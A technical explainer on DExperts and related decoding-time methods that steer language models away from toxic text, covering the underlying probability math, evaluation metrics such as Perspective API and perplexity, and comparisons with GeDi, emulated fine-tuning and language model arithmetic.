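# Steering language models with expert and anti-expert models: DExperts and related methods for detoxification and sentiment control

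## Background: how a language model's output can be steered while it writes

Controlled text generation means getting a language model to continue a text with a wanted attribute, such as a positive tone, or without an unwanted one, such as abuse. DExperts, short for "decoding-time experts", does this by intervening each time the model chooses the next word, without changing the model itself. Liu, Sap and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced the method in *DExperts*, published in August 2021 at ACL-IJCNLP, that year's main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

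Two additional language models can steer the output of a language model (the base model) while it writes. The expert is tuned on text with the wanted attribute, and the anti-expert is tuned on text with the unwanted one. All three models score every candidate for the next word, and the difference between the expert's and anti-expert's scores raises or lowers each candidate's chances.

### From a prompt to the next token

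Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, as the base model. GPT-2 predates chat assistants and continues the text it is given, called the prompt. Liu and colleagues use the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" as their running example because the sentence can continue with an assault or something harmless, and the next word may determine which.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, the units that the model reads and produces. The usual method is byte pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted from data compression. It starts with single characters and merges the most frequent neighboring pair into a new symbol, repeating this a fixed number of times. Common words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

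Given the tokens so far, a language model estimates how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these estimates,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}),$$

so generation can proceed one token at a time: pick a token, append it to the text, run the model again.

The model does not output probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one unnormalized score per token, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

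$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only the tokens "her", "his" and "some" could follow "he grabbed", and that their logits were 3, 2 and 1. The softmax gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Adding 1 to the logit of "his" multiplies its odds against each other token by $e$, about 2.7, so "his" and "her" now have a probability of 47 percent each. Anyone who can edit the logits before the softmax can therefore steer the text without changing anything inside the model.

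The choice of one token can change the rest of the text, since every later token depends on it. In the slides for *DExperts* (Smith, Bhagavatula and colleagues), the unsteered model continues the example with "her hand" and then a struggle. With DExperts, the man grabs "the car keys off the hook on the wall" and flees the house.

The next step is to pick a token from the distribution, and the obvious methods work badly. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue texts using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation overall, and got phrases repeating in endless loops. When they sampled at random from the full distribution, they got incoherent text. They attributed the incoherence to the distribution's "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold enough probability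 that sampling occasionally picks one and the passage stops making sense.

Their remedy was nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling. It sorts the tokens from most to least probable, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, rescales those probabilities to sum to one, and draws from the set. In the toy example with $p=0.9$, "her" and "his" together hold 91 percent, so "some" drops out and the other two rise to 73 and 27 percent. The size of the set adapts to the context, whereas top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. Temperature, a third method, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax, and a constant below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

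Holtzman and colleagues made an empirical case for cutting off the tail of low-probability tokens. Four years later, *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) added a theoretical one. It proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model only approximates.

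### Toxic continuations and the cost of retraining

By 2020 it was clear that models of this kind produced abusive text even when unprovoked. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five language models a large set of harmless sentence openings and sampled 25 continuations of each. For GPT-2, 48 percent of these openings led to at least one toxic continuation. The figure for GPT-3 was 50 percent, even though it is more than a thousand times larger than the GPT-2 version tested. Some of the worst openings looked entirely innocent. They contained an opening quotation mark or ended with an unfinished phrase like "full of". The training data was the likely source, since Gehman and colleagues found a significant amount of offensive and otherwise toxic material in GPT-2's web training text and its open replica.

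The standard way to change a model's behavior is fine-tuning, which continues its training on a smaller, selected body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers learned in training, to fit that text. This was affordable for GPT-2, but Liu and colleagues judged it increasingly impractical for most researchers with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Outsiders could also use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's interface.

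Liu and colleagues measured DExperts against four earlier methods, two of which work through training:

- Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT), the subject of *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), continues a model's original training on text from a chosen domain. For detoxification, the domain was about 150,000 web documents with very low toxicity scores.
- Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a new model of 1.63 billion parameters on texts that each began with a control code, a label for the kind of text to follow. A user who starts with the code "Reviews" and a rating of 5.0 gets something like an enthusiastic product review.

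The other two leave the base model's weights alone and act during generation:

- In PPLM, from Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, a small classifier estimates whether the text has the wanted attribute. Before each token, the classifier's gradients nudge the model's hidden states, its stored intermediate results for the text so far, in the direction that raises the estimate.
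- In GeDi, from Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, a smaller model predicts the next token twice, once under a code for the wanted class and once under a code for the unwanted class. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into a probability, for every candidate token, that the text belongs to the wanted class.

Gehman and colleagues tested steering methods available in 2020 on GPT-2. Without steering, 48 percent of harmless prompts had a toxic continuation. A blocklist of swearwords and slurs reduced this only to 43 percent, while DAPT reduced it to 23 percent and PPLM to 17 percent. The PPLM figure may be too low, because they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt for that method, and fewer samples give fewer chances of finding a toxic one. They sampled fewer because PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Krause and colleagues found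 that GeDi was more than 30 times as fast as PPLM.

Liu and colleagues objected that training-based methods, besides being expensive, can make a model's output more like the training text but cannot steer it away from unwanted text. For example, a model trained further on clean documents never learns from examples of the abuse it should avoid. GeDi does use the contrast between wanted and unwanted text, which makes it the method most similar to DExperts. However, GeDi first converts that contrast into a classifier's probability, whereas DExperts directly applies the predictions of its expert and anti-expert models.

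### How the experiments measure toxicity, fluency and diversity

The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset built by Gehman and colleagues. They took sentences from a corpus of web pages linked on Reddit, drew 25,000 from each of four equal bands of toxicity, and cut every sentence in half. The first halves, which average about 12 tokens, became the 100,000 prompts. About 22,000 of these are toxic. Liu and colleagues tested on a random 10,000 of the nontoxic prompts because they were concerned with users who get toxic text without asking for it.

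The toxicity scores come from Perspective API, a free online classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make people leave a discussion. From the scores of 25 continuations per prompt, Gehman and colleagues computed two figures that later work took over:

- Maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts.
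- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both measures describe the worst of many attempts, so they look more alarming than a per-text rate. A toxicity probability near one half doesn't mean that half of the model's continuations are toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance of only 2.6 percent would produce GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48. Real prompts differ in risk, so this estimate only gives a sense of scale.

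Researchers disagree about what a Perspective score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw calibrated the classifier. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that the calibration refers to an artificial dataset, half toxic and half not, so the score corresponds to neither the severity of a comment nor the agreement among readers. The objection seems right, and it weakens absolute scores more than comparisons between two methods scored at the same time. A comparison can still mislead if the classifier's errors favor one method. Perspective overrates the toxicity of African-American English and of harmless sentences that mention a minority identity. It also tracks human opinion less closely on machine-written text. Three RealToxicityPrompts authors rated 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, and their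 ratings had a correlation with Perspective of 0.83 for the documents but 0.65 for the outputs.

Hartmann and colleagues also call the field's evaluations circular because researchers trained systems on Perspective's labels and then used Perspective to score them. They cite DExperts as an example, but this is not quite accurate. Liu and colleagues tuned their toxicity models on comments labeled by human annotators, while Perspective was used to select the training text for the DAPT baseline. However, the comments came from a competition run by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective, so the training labels and Perspective's scores reflect roughly the same notion of toxicity. Liu and colleagues added a human evaluation because of Perspective's known biases.

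Perspective API closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so anyone who wants to repeat the measurements has until then. Hartmann and colleagues counted 241 papers that use or study it, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw has also retrained the classifier without notice, so scores from different years do not match.

A steering method can always lower toxicity by wrecking the text, and two further measures guard against that. The first is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model:

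$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 25 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Liu and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and treated low values as a sign of fluency. But repetitive text also has very low perplexity, and Holtzman and colleagues argue that the perplexity of good output should be close to that of human writing, not below it. GPT-2 XL is also a larger version of the base model, so a low value shows that a text is typical of GPT-2, not necessarily that it is well written.

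The second measure is the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n words) divided by the length of the text. Liu and colleagues took it from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015), which tried to stop dialogue systems from answering "I don't know" to everything. Liu and colleagues count distinct single words for Dist-1, pairs for Dist-2 and triples for Dist-3 among the 25 continuations of a prompt. For example, "He ran and he ran" has five words, three of them different, so its Dist-1 is 0.6. Perplexity and distinct n-grams need to be read together, because a text stuck in a loop scores well on perplexity and badly on diversity, while random gibberish does the reverse.

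## The formula and why it is called a product of experts

DExperts combines its three models through their logits. With $z$ for the base model's logits, $z^+$ for the expert's and $z^-$ for the anti-expert's, Liu and colleagues compute the new distribution over the next token as

$$\tilde P=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z+\alpha\,(z^+-z^-)\big).$$

The user sets the control strength $\alpha$. At zero, the base model's distribution is unchanged, and larger values push it further in the direction of the difference between the expert and the anti-expert.

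Because the softmax exponentiates, adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities. Before rescaling, a token $v$ has the weight

$$e^{z_v+\alpha(z^+_v-z^-_v)}=e^{z_v}\left(\frac{e^{z^+_v}}{e^{z^-_v}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Each exponentiated logit equals that model's probability for $v$ times the model's softmax denominator. The denominators are the same for every token, so they multiply all the weights by one common constant, and rescaling the weights to sum to one removes it. This leaves

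$$\tilde P(v)\;\propto\;P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $\propto$ means "equal up to a factor shared by all tokens".

The expert and anti-expert affect the output only through the ratio $P^+/P^-$. If both give a token the same probability, high or low, its weight doesn't change. This is useful because the two tuned models have learned mostly the same things, such as grammar and the vocabulary of their training text, and the division cancels what they share.

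### A worked example

In Liu and colleagues' "he grabbed" example, the anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his". The table below assumes that only "her", "his" and "the" could come next. The probabilities in its first three rows are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | her | his | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expert | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
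| Anti-expert | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expert divided by anti-expert | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| DExperts, $\alpha=1$ | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| DExperts, $\alpha=2$ | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Anti-expert only, $\alpha=2$ | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.16 |

At $\alpha=1$, the products of the base probabilities and the ratios are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.20. They add up to 1.2, and dividing each by 1.2 gives the probabilities in the table. At $\alpha=2$, the ratios are squared, so the products are 0.125, 1.875 and 0.20.

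The effect of the control strength $\alpha$ is exponential. In the base model, "his" is 0.6 times as likely as "her". Each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies that by 5 (2.5 divided by 0.5), so "his" is 3 times as likely at $\alpha=1$ and 15 times as likely at $\alpha=2$, the value that Liu and colleagues used for detoxification. The word "the" has a ratio of 1, but its probability still drops from 0.20 to 0.09 at $\alpha=2$ because "his" takes up so much of the total probability.

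### Hinton's products, and what division changes

The name comes from Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*. He proposed to model complicated data with several simpler models, which he called experts, by multiplying the probabilities they give to a data point $d$ and renormalizing:

$$p(d)=\frac{\prod_m f_m(d)}{\sum_c\prod_m f_m(c)},$$

where $f_m$ is the $m$-th expert and $c$ runs over all possible data points.

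The usual alternative is a mixture, which averages the models. Unlike a product, a mixture can't be sharper than the models in it. Averaging the base model and the expert from the table gives 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Multiplying them gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, because "the" gets a low probability from both. Hinton gives the example of a product that models sentences, where one expert checks that the tenses agree, another that subject and verb agree in number, and a third that adjectives come in the usual order. A sentence needs a reasonable probability from every expert, because a value near zero from any one of them makes the product small.

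DExperts uses Hinton's rule for combining models but not his training method. Hinton's paper is mostly about training the experts together, which is difficult because the normalizing sum covers every possible data point. Liu and colleagues tune their two models separately and multiply probabilities one token at a time, so their sum covers only the vocabulary. In Hinton's formulation, a data point for text would be a whole sequence, and normalizing once over all sequences generally gives a different distribution from normalizing at every token.

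The DExperts formula is a product of three factors: $P$, $(P^+)^\alpha$ and $(1/P^-)^\alpha$. The last is not a probability, but Hinton says in a footnote that a factor only has to be positive, so the name "product of experts" is defensible. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, use the same formula to make models behave as if they had never seen certain training data, and they treat the last two factors together as a single "domain expert" that multiplies the base model.

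However, multiplying by a probability can never increase a token's weight, because a probability is at most 1, while dividing by a probability can increase the weight without limit. Suppose the example had a fourth token, "quinoa", with a probability of 0.001 under both the base model and the expert and 0.00001 under the anti-expert. The ratio of expert to anti-expert probability would be 100. At $\alpha=2$ the token's weight would be $0.001\times100^2=10$, while the other three tokens together weigh about 2.2, so the steered model would sample "quinoa" 82 percent of the time.

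Liu and colleagues say their formula gives a token high probability only if it is likely under both the base model and the expert and unlikely under the anti-expert. "Quinoa" is a counterexample because it is improbable under all three models, yet the formula can still give it a high probability if the expert's probability for it is many times the anti-expert's. Language models also estimate such tiny probabilities poorly, so a ratio of 100 between the two may be mostly noise. These problems are smaller in practice because Liu and colleagues first discard every token that is unlikely under the base model.

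The negative exponent also costs the method a mathematical guarantee. Hinton relates his products to logarithmic opinion pools, an older way of merging forecasts by averaging their log probabilities with nonnegative weights $w_m$ that sum to one. The guarantee concerns the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are identical. For a pool of distributions $Q_m$ and a true distribution $P_{\text{true}}$,

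$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{\text{true}}\,\Big\|\,\tfrac1Z\prod_m Q_m^{w_m}\Big)\le\sum_m w_m\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{true}}\,\|\,Q_m),$$

so the pool is at least as close to the truth as its members are on average. The gap between the two sides is $\log(1/Z)$, where $Z$ is the sum of the weights before rescaling, and in a real pool $Z$ never exceeds one.

The exponents in DExperts are $1$, $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. They sum to one, but because one of them is negative, $Z$ can exceed one. In the example, $Z$ is 1.2 at $\alpha=1$ and 2.2 at $\alpha=2$. The benefits of pooling several opinions therefore can't justify DExperts.

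### Doing without the expert

Someone may have examples of abuse but no matching collection of harmless text. Liu and colleagues cover this case by putting the base model in the expert's place. Substituting $z$ for $z^+$ gives

$$\tilde P=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z+\alpha(z-z^-)\big)=\mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)z-\alpha z^-\big),$$

or, in probabilities, $P^{1+\alpha}/(P^-)^{\alpha}$ up to rescaling. Classifier-free guidance has the same algebraic form, with the base model under another prompt as its own anti-expert.

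With the numbers from the table and $\alpha=2$, "her" falls only to 0.28, compared with 0.06 for the full method, because the base model is closer to the anti-expert than the expert is. The ratio of base to anti-expert is 0.83 for "her" and 1.5 for "his", so each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies the odds of "his" against "her" by 1.8 instead of 5. Making "his" 15 times as likely as "her" would take an $\alpha$ of about 5.5.

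Increasing $\alpha$ also amplifies the base model's existing preferences, because the formula raises the base probabilities to the power $1+\alpha$. With $\alpha=2$, they are cubed, which by itself would lift "her" from 0.50 to 0.78. Dividing by the anti-expert's probabilities has to offset this increase before it has any net effect. Where the anti-expert spreads its probability evenly, the division offsets nothing, and the output concentrates on the base model's most likely tokens.

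The ratio also reflects every difference between the two models, including those unrelated to the attribute. Liu and colleagues tuned their anti-expert on toxic online comments, while the base model had learned from web pages. Dividing the base model's probability by the anti-expert's therefore penalizes the style of online comments as well as abuse. An expert tuned on nontoxic comments from the same source cancels much of that style, which is the reason Liu and colleagues give for using one.

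Krause and colleagues make the same point about GeDi with models tuned on movie reviews. On their own, these models tend to predict words like "cinematic" in any context, but comparing the positive and negative predictions cancels that tendency. Merchant and Levy faced this problem when choosing training data, because one of their two benchmarks had about nine times as much text to keep as to forget. They tuned one small model on all the text and another on everything except the text to forget. If they had tuned one model on each part, the contrast between the models would have reflected the amount of training as well as the content.

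### The ratio as odds

Bayes' rule gives the ratio a meaning. Let $a$ stand for "this text has the wanted attribute" and $\bar a$ for "this text has the unwanted one", and let $x$ be the text so far. If the expert's probabilities are those of the next token in wanted texts and the anti-expert's are those in unwanted texts, then

$$\frac{P(a\mid x,v)}{P(\bar a\mid x,v)}=\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(\bar a\mid x)}\cdot\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}.$$

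The left side is the odds that the text is of the wanted kind after $v$ is added. The first factor on the right is the odds before $v$ is added. This factor is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels in the rescaling. DExperts therefore in effect multiplies each base probability by the left-side odds raised to the power $\alpha$.

GeDi starts from the same two predictions but multiplies by the probability $P(a\mid x,v)$, raised to a power $\omega$ greater than one. When a probability $p$ is small, the odds $p/(1-p)$ are nearly equal to it, so both methods suppress clearly unwanted tokens to a similar degree. The methods differ more when $p$ is close to one. At $\omega=1$, GeDi gives almost the same weight to a token that makes the text 99 percent likely to be harmless as to one that makes it 99.99 percent likely, although their odds differ by a factor of about 100.

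GeDi follows Bayes' rule more closely than DExperts does. Under Bayes' rule, conditioning the base model on the wanted attribute means multiplying its probabilities by the probability of that attribute, with an exponent of one. In the table's invented numbers, the base distribution is exactly one third of the expert's plus two thirds of the anti-expert's, as it would be if a third of all continuations were harmless. The probability of a harmless text is then 20 percent after "her", 56 percent after "his" and 33 percent after "the". Multiplying the base model by these and rescaling gives 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, which is the expert's own distribution. Even at $\alpha=1$, DExperts goes further, to 0.21, 0.63 and 0.17. It exaggerates the features that distinguish harmless text instead of reproducing the harmless part of what the base model would write.

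GeDi and DExperts also treat context differently. Suppose the ratios are still those in the table, but the text so far makes a harmless outcome 99 times as likely as a toxic one. GeDi's probability of a harmless outcome is then at least 98 percent for all three words, so at $\omega=1$ it barely changes the base model's predictions. In DExperts the 99 to 1 odds cancel out, and it still makes "his" three times as likely as "her". The difference will be smaller in real text, where the ratios also change with the context. Krause and colleagues also reduce the effect of long contexts by raising the probability of the text under each class to a power that shrinks as the text gets longer.

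Liu and colleagues concluded from their experiments that combining the models' predictions directly steers better than turning them into class probabilities. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of that choice, because they ran GeDi with its developers' released model, which was also trained differently from their own experts.

*Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation* (Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues, 2022) tests a related choice more cleanly, by steering GPT-2 Large with an ordinary toxicity classifier. If the classifier gives a text the toxicity probability $q$, a token's probability can be multiplied by a power of $1-q$, which never exceeds one, or divided by a power of $q$, which can increase it without limit. On 1,000 nontoxic prompts, dividing removed significantly more toxicity and gave lower perplexity. Sitdikov and colleagues point out that $\log(1-q)$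 hardly changes until $q$ reaches about 0.4, so multiplying barely distinguishes between harmless and slightly doubtful tokens, whereas $-\log q$ drops steeply from the start. The odds $(1-q)/q$ combine both factors. The result therefore supports the unbounded weight in DExperts, though only indirectly, since the signal came from a classifier rather than a pair of language models.

Interpreting the ratio of expert to anti-expert probabilities as odds assumes that the two models represent the wanted and unwanted parts of the text the base model generates. This assumption is false for detoxification. Liu and colleagues trained both models on online comments. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators did and as nontoxic if none did, and left out the rest. The ratio therefore gives the odds that a clear-cut online comment is nontoxic, but DExperts applies it to text that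 is usually not a comment.

### The ratio as a reward

The formula is also the exact solution to a trade-off. Suppose someone wants a distribution $\pi$ over the next token that favors tokens with a high reward $r(v)$ but stays close to the base model. One way to express this is to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\sum_v\pi(v)\,r(v)-\beta\sum_v\pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{P(v)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from the base model, and $\beta>0$ sets the price of moving away from it. Putting everything under one logarithm gives

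$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_v\pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{P(v)\,e^{r(v)/\beta}}.$$

Now let $Z=\sum_v P(v)e^{r(v)/\beta}$ and $\pi^*(v)=P(v)e^{r(v)/\beta}/Z$, which is a proper distribution. Then

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only for $\pi=\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best choice. With the reward $r(v)=\log\big(P^+(v)/P^-(v)\big)$ it becomes

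$$\pi^*(v)\;\propto\;P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which is DExperts with $\alpha=1/\beta$. Doubling the control strength means halving the price of departing from the base model.

In the example with $\beta=1$, the unchanged base model scores $-0.07$. Always choosing "his" gives the highest reward, 0.92, but a penalty of 1.20 lowers the score to $-0.29$. The DExperts distribution scores 0.18, the highest possible score.

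The formula is optimal for a single token, but the derivation ignores the tokens that follow, so a choice that looks good now may lead to a bad sentence. The derivation also takes the reward as given. Any two models that give every token some probability define a log ratio, and the formula is optimal for that ratio even if the ratio has nothing to do with toxicity.

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to treat the log ratio as a reward. A common way to tune assistants is to train a model to earn a high reward while a KL penalty keeps it close to its pretrained version. The solution has the form just derived, except that it covers whole responses. It follows that any tuned model, even one trained without a reward, is the best solution for some reward, namely the log ratio between the tuned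 model and its pretrained version. Mitchell and colleagues call this the implicit reward.

This covers the tuned models in DExperts as well. If expert and anti-expert started from the same pretrained model $P_0$, then

$$\log\frac{P^+}{P^-}=\log\frac{P^+}{P_0}-\log\frac{P^-}{P_0},$$

so the DExperts reward is the expert's implicit reward minus the anti-expert's.

Mitchell and colleagues take the reward from a small model and apply it to a large one, which they call emulated fine-tuning. For instance, they subtract the log probabilities of the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from those of its chat version, then add the difference to the log probabilities of the pretrained 70-billion-parameter model. The result should resemble a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, without the need to fine-tune it directly. Proxy-tuning uses the same arithmetic.

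One of their illustrations uses the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but doesn't reliably pick the right one. The large pretrained model favors the right place over other places, but also gives a lot of probability to his year of birth. The small pair's ratio favors places over years, so multiplying it by the large model's probabilities produces the right answer.

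In a wider test, GPT-4 rated answers from three families of models to 256 prompts from each of two datasets. On average, the combination closed nearly 70 percent of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Its gains in helpfulness were smaller, and helpfulness depended more on the size of the tuned model. A small model's ratio can therefore steer a much larger model, but the result is not equivalent to tuning the large model itself.

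Merchant and Levy rely on the same transfer and justify it by importance sampling, which corrects samples from the wrong distribution by weighting each one by the ratio of its probability under the right distribution to its probability under the wrong one. Here the right distribution is that of a large model retrained without the unwanted data. Retraining the large model is too expensive, so they use the ratio between two small models' probabilities in place of the ratio between the large models'. If the two ratios were equal, $\alpha=1$ would be the correct exponent. On both benchmarks, the output was closest to a retrained model's when $\alpha$ was about 1.5, so the small models' ratio seems to understate the difference between the large models. None of the derivations determines $\alpha$ in advance, and Liu and colleagues also chose theirs by looking at results.

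### Several models at once

Liu and colleagues note that their formula can take more than one expert or anti-expert, simply by adding or subtracting further logits, but they did not try it. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, worked out the general case. They look for the distribution $\pi$ that minimizes a weighted sum of divergences from any number of models $Q_i$,

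$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,Q_i),$$

where a positive weight $\lambda_i$ pulls $\pi$ toward a model and a negative one pushes it away. The solution is

$$\pi=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i\log Q_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}\right).$$

Every model must give every token a nonzero probability, because otherwise some of the logarithms are infinite. The weights must also add up to a positive number. If the sum were negative, the problem would become one of getting as far as possible from some distribution, which has no useful answer.

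DExperts has the weights $1$, $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. They sum to one whatever $\alpha$ is, so the method meets the second condition at any control strength. With these weights, the terms in $\log\pi$ that come from the expert and the anti-expert cancel, and the objective reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,P)-\alpha\sum_v\pi(v)\log\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}.$$

This is the trade-off between reward and penalty again, divided by $-\beta$. The two justifications sound different but are the same piece of mathematics.

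The condition limits the weights when someone subtracts an anti-expert without adding an expert. If the base model has weight 1 and the anti-expert has weight $-\lambda$, then $\lambda$ must be below one. Dividing by the sum $1-\lambda$ gives the anti-expert-only form with $\alpha=\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda=0.6$ corresponds to $\alpha=1.5$ and $\lambda=0.9$ to $\alpha=9$.

Dekoninck and colleagues use the framework to write formulas with many terms. One formula takes a model prompted to write for children, subtracts 0.6 times the same model prompted to write for adults, and adds a classifier for formal language. The combined model produces a fairy tale. When they varied one weight at a time over 1,000 tasks, the corresponding attribute generally strengthened smoothly and roughly linearly with the weight.

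Their framework also allows the weights on the models to differ from token to token, as long as they add up to the same total for every token. This makes it possible to prevent the runaway token weights that division can cause. Dekoninck and colleagues define the union of two models as the higher of their two probabilities for each token, and they subtract the union of the anti-expert and the base model instead of the anti-expert alone. A token then keeps its original weight if the base model gives it at least as high a probability as the anti-expert does. Only tokens to which the anti-expert gives a higher probability lose weight, and no token gains weight except through the rescaling applied to all tokens.

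In the running example, only "her" is more likely under the anti-expert than under the base model. Subtracting the union at a strength equivalent to $\alpha=2$ gives 0.41 for "her", 0.35 for "his" and 0.24 for "the". "His" and "the" keep their original 3:2 ratio, whereas the plain anti-expert-only form makes "his" more than three times as likely as "the".

Dekoninck and colleagues compared the two forms on replies to 2,000 toxic messages from the 4chan forum /pol/. The anti-expert was the same model with a prompt that encourages toxicity. The table gives the replies' average toxicity, as scored by Perspective API, and their perplexity under the unsteered model.

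| | Llama 2 13B | Pythia 12B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.288 / 13.5 | 0.264 / 22.9 | 0.269 / 19.8 |
| Anti-expert subtracted, weight 0.6 | 0.208 / 12.7 | 0.183 / 32.4 | 0.190 / 23.1 |
| Union subtracted, weight 0.96 | 0.201 / 11.1 | 0.170 / 22.9 | 0.193 / 19.7 |

The union lowers toxicity about as much as plain subtraction does, but with better perplexity. This is especially true for Pythia, where plain subtraction raises perplexity by more than 40 percent and the union leaves it unchanged. When GPT-4 judged pairs of replies for toxicity and relevance, it chose the union's reply in 40 or 41 percent of cases and the other reply in 32 to 38 percent, and the rest were ties. The union's lead was modest, and on Llama 2 it was only two percentage points.

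## Generating text with three models at once

DExperts applies its formula anew for every token. All three models make a prediction at each step, and the token that comes out becomes part of the text they all read at the next one. With the settings that Liu and colleagues used for detoxification, a step goes as follows:

1. The base model, the expert and the anti-expert read the same text, which is the prompt plus everything generated so far. Each outputs one logit for every token in the vocabulary.
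2. Candidate truncation keeps only the base model's nucleus, the tokens that nucleus sampling with $p=0.9$ would allow. Every other token gets a base logit of minus infinity.
3. The program adds $\alpha(z^+-z^-)$ to the base logits, with $\alpha=2$.
4. The softmax turns the sums into probabilities. A logit of minus infinity becomes a probability of zero, whatever the other two models add to it.
5. The program draws one token at random from this distribution, at temperature 1 and without truncating a second time.
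6. It appends the token to the text and goes back to step 1, for up to 20 tokens.

With $r(v)=P^+(v)/P^-(v)$ for the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability and $V'$ for the nucleus, a token in $V'$ has the probability

$$\tilde P(v)=\frac{P(v)\,r(v)^{\alpha}}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{u\in V'}P(u)\,r(u)^{\alpha}.$$

The normalizer $Z_t$ makes the probabilities at step $t$ sum to one.

In the "he grabbed" example, "her" and "his" together have only 80 percent of the base model's probability, so the nucleus also includes "the". If the program draws "his", all three models next score the possible continuations of "he grabbed his". The anti-expert estimates how a toxic comment would continue from the steered text, even if a toxic comment is unlikely to begin that way, instead of generating a separate toxic text for comparison.

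The subtraction only makes sense if the three lists of logits refer to the same tokens, so the models must share a tokenizer, as the different sizes of GPT-2 do. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines models with different tokenizers by converting their predictions into probabilities for single bytes, the units in which computers store text. This is much slower because a token usually consists of several bytes.

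### Why truncation comes before the subtraction

As the "quinoa" example showed, dividing by the anti-expert's probabilities can give an unlikely token most of the probability. This can happen even if the token is less likely under the expert than under the base model. Suppose its probability is 0.001 under the base model, 0.0001 under the expert and 0.0000001 under the anti-expert. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is 1,000, so at $\alpha=2$ the formula multiplies the token's weight by a million, from 0.001 to 1,000. If the ratio is about 1 for all other tokens, this token ends up with 99.9 percent of the probability.

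Ordinary nucleus sampling on the combined distribution would make this worse, because the bad token's probability alone exceeds the 0.9 threshold and the nucleus would contain nothing else. Truncating the base model's distribution first usually removes such a token before the ratio can raise its probability.

Such extreme ratios are also mostly noise. The anti-expert was trained on about 10 million tokens of toxic comments, too few to distinguish a word that follows a particular phrase once in a million times from one that follows it once in ten million. At $\alpha=2$, that difference changes the word's weight by a factor of 100.

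The protection is incomplete because the nucleus grows when the base model spreads probability over many tokens. If hundreds of tokens are about equally likely, the nucleus can include one with a probability of 0.001, and an extreme ratio can still raise its probability. Contrastive decoding, a later method, instead uses a cut-off relative to the probability of the most likely token.

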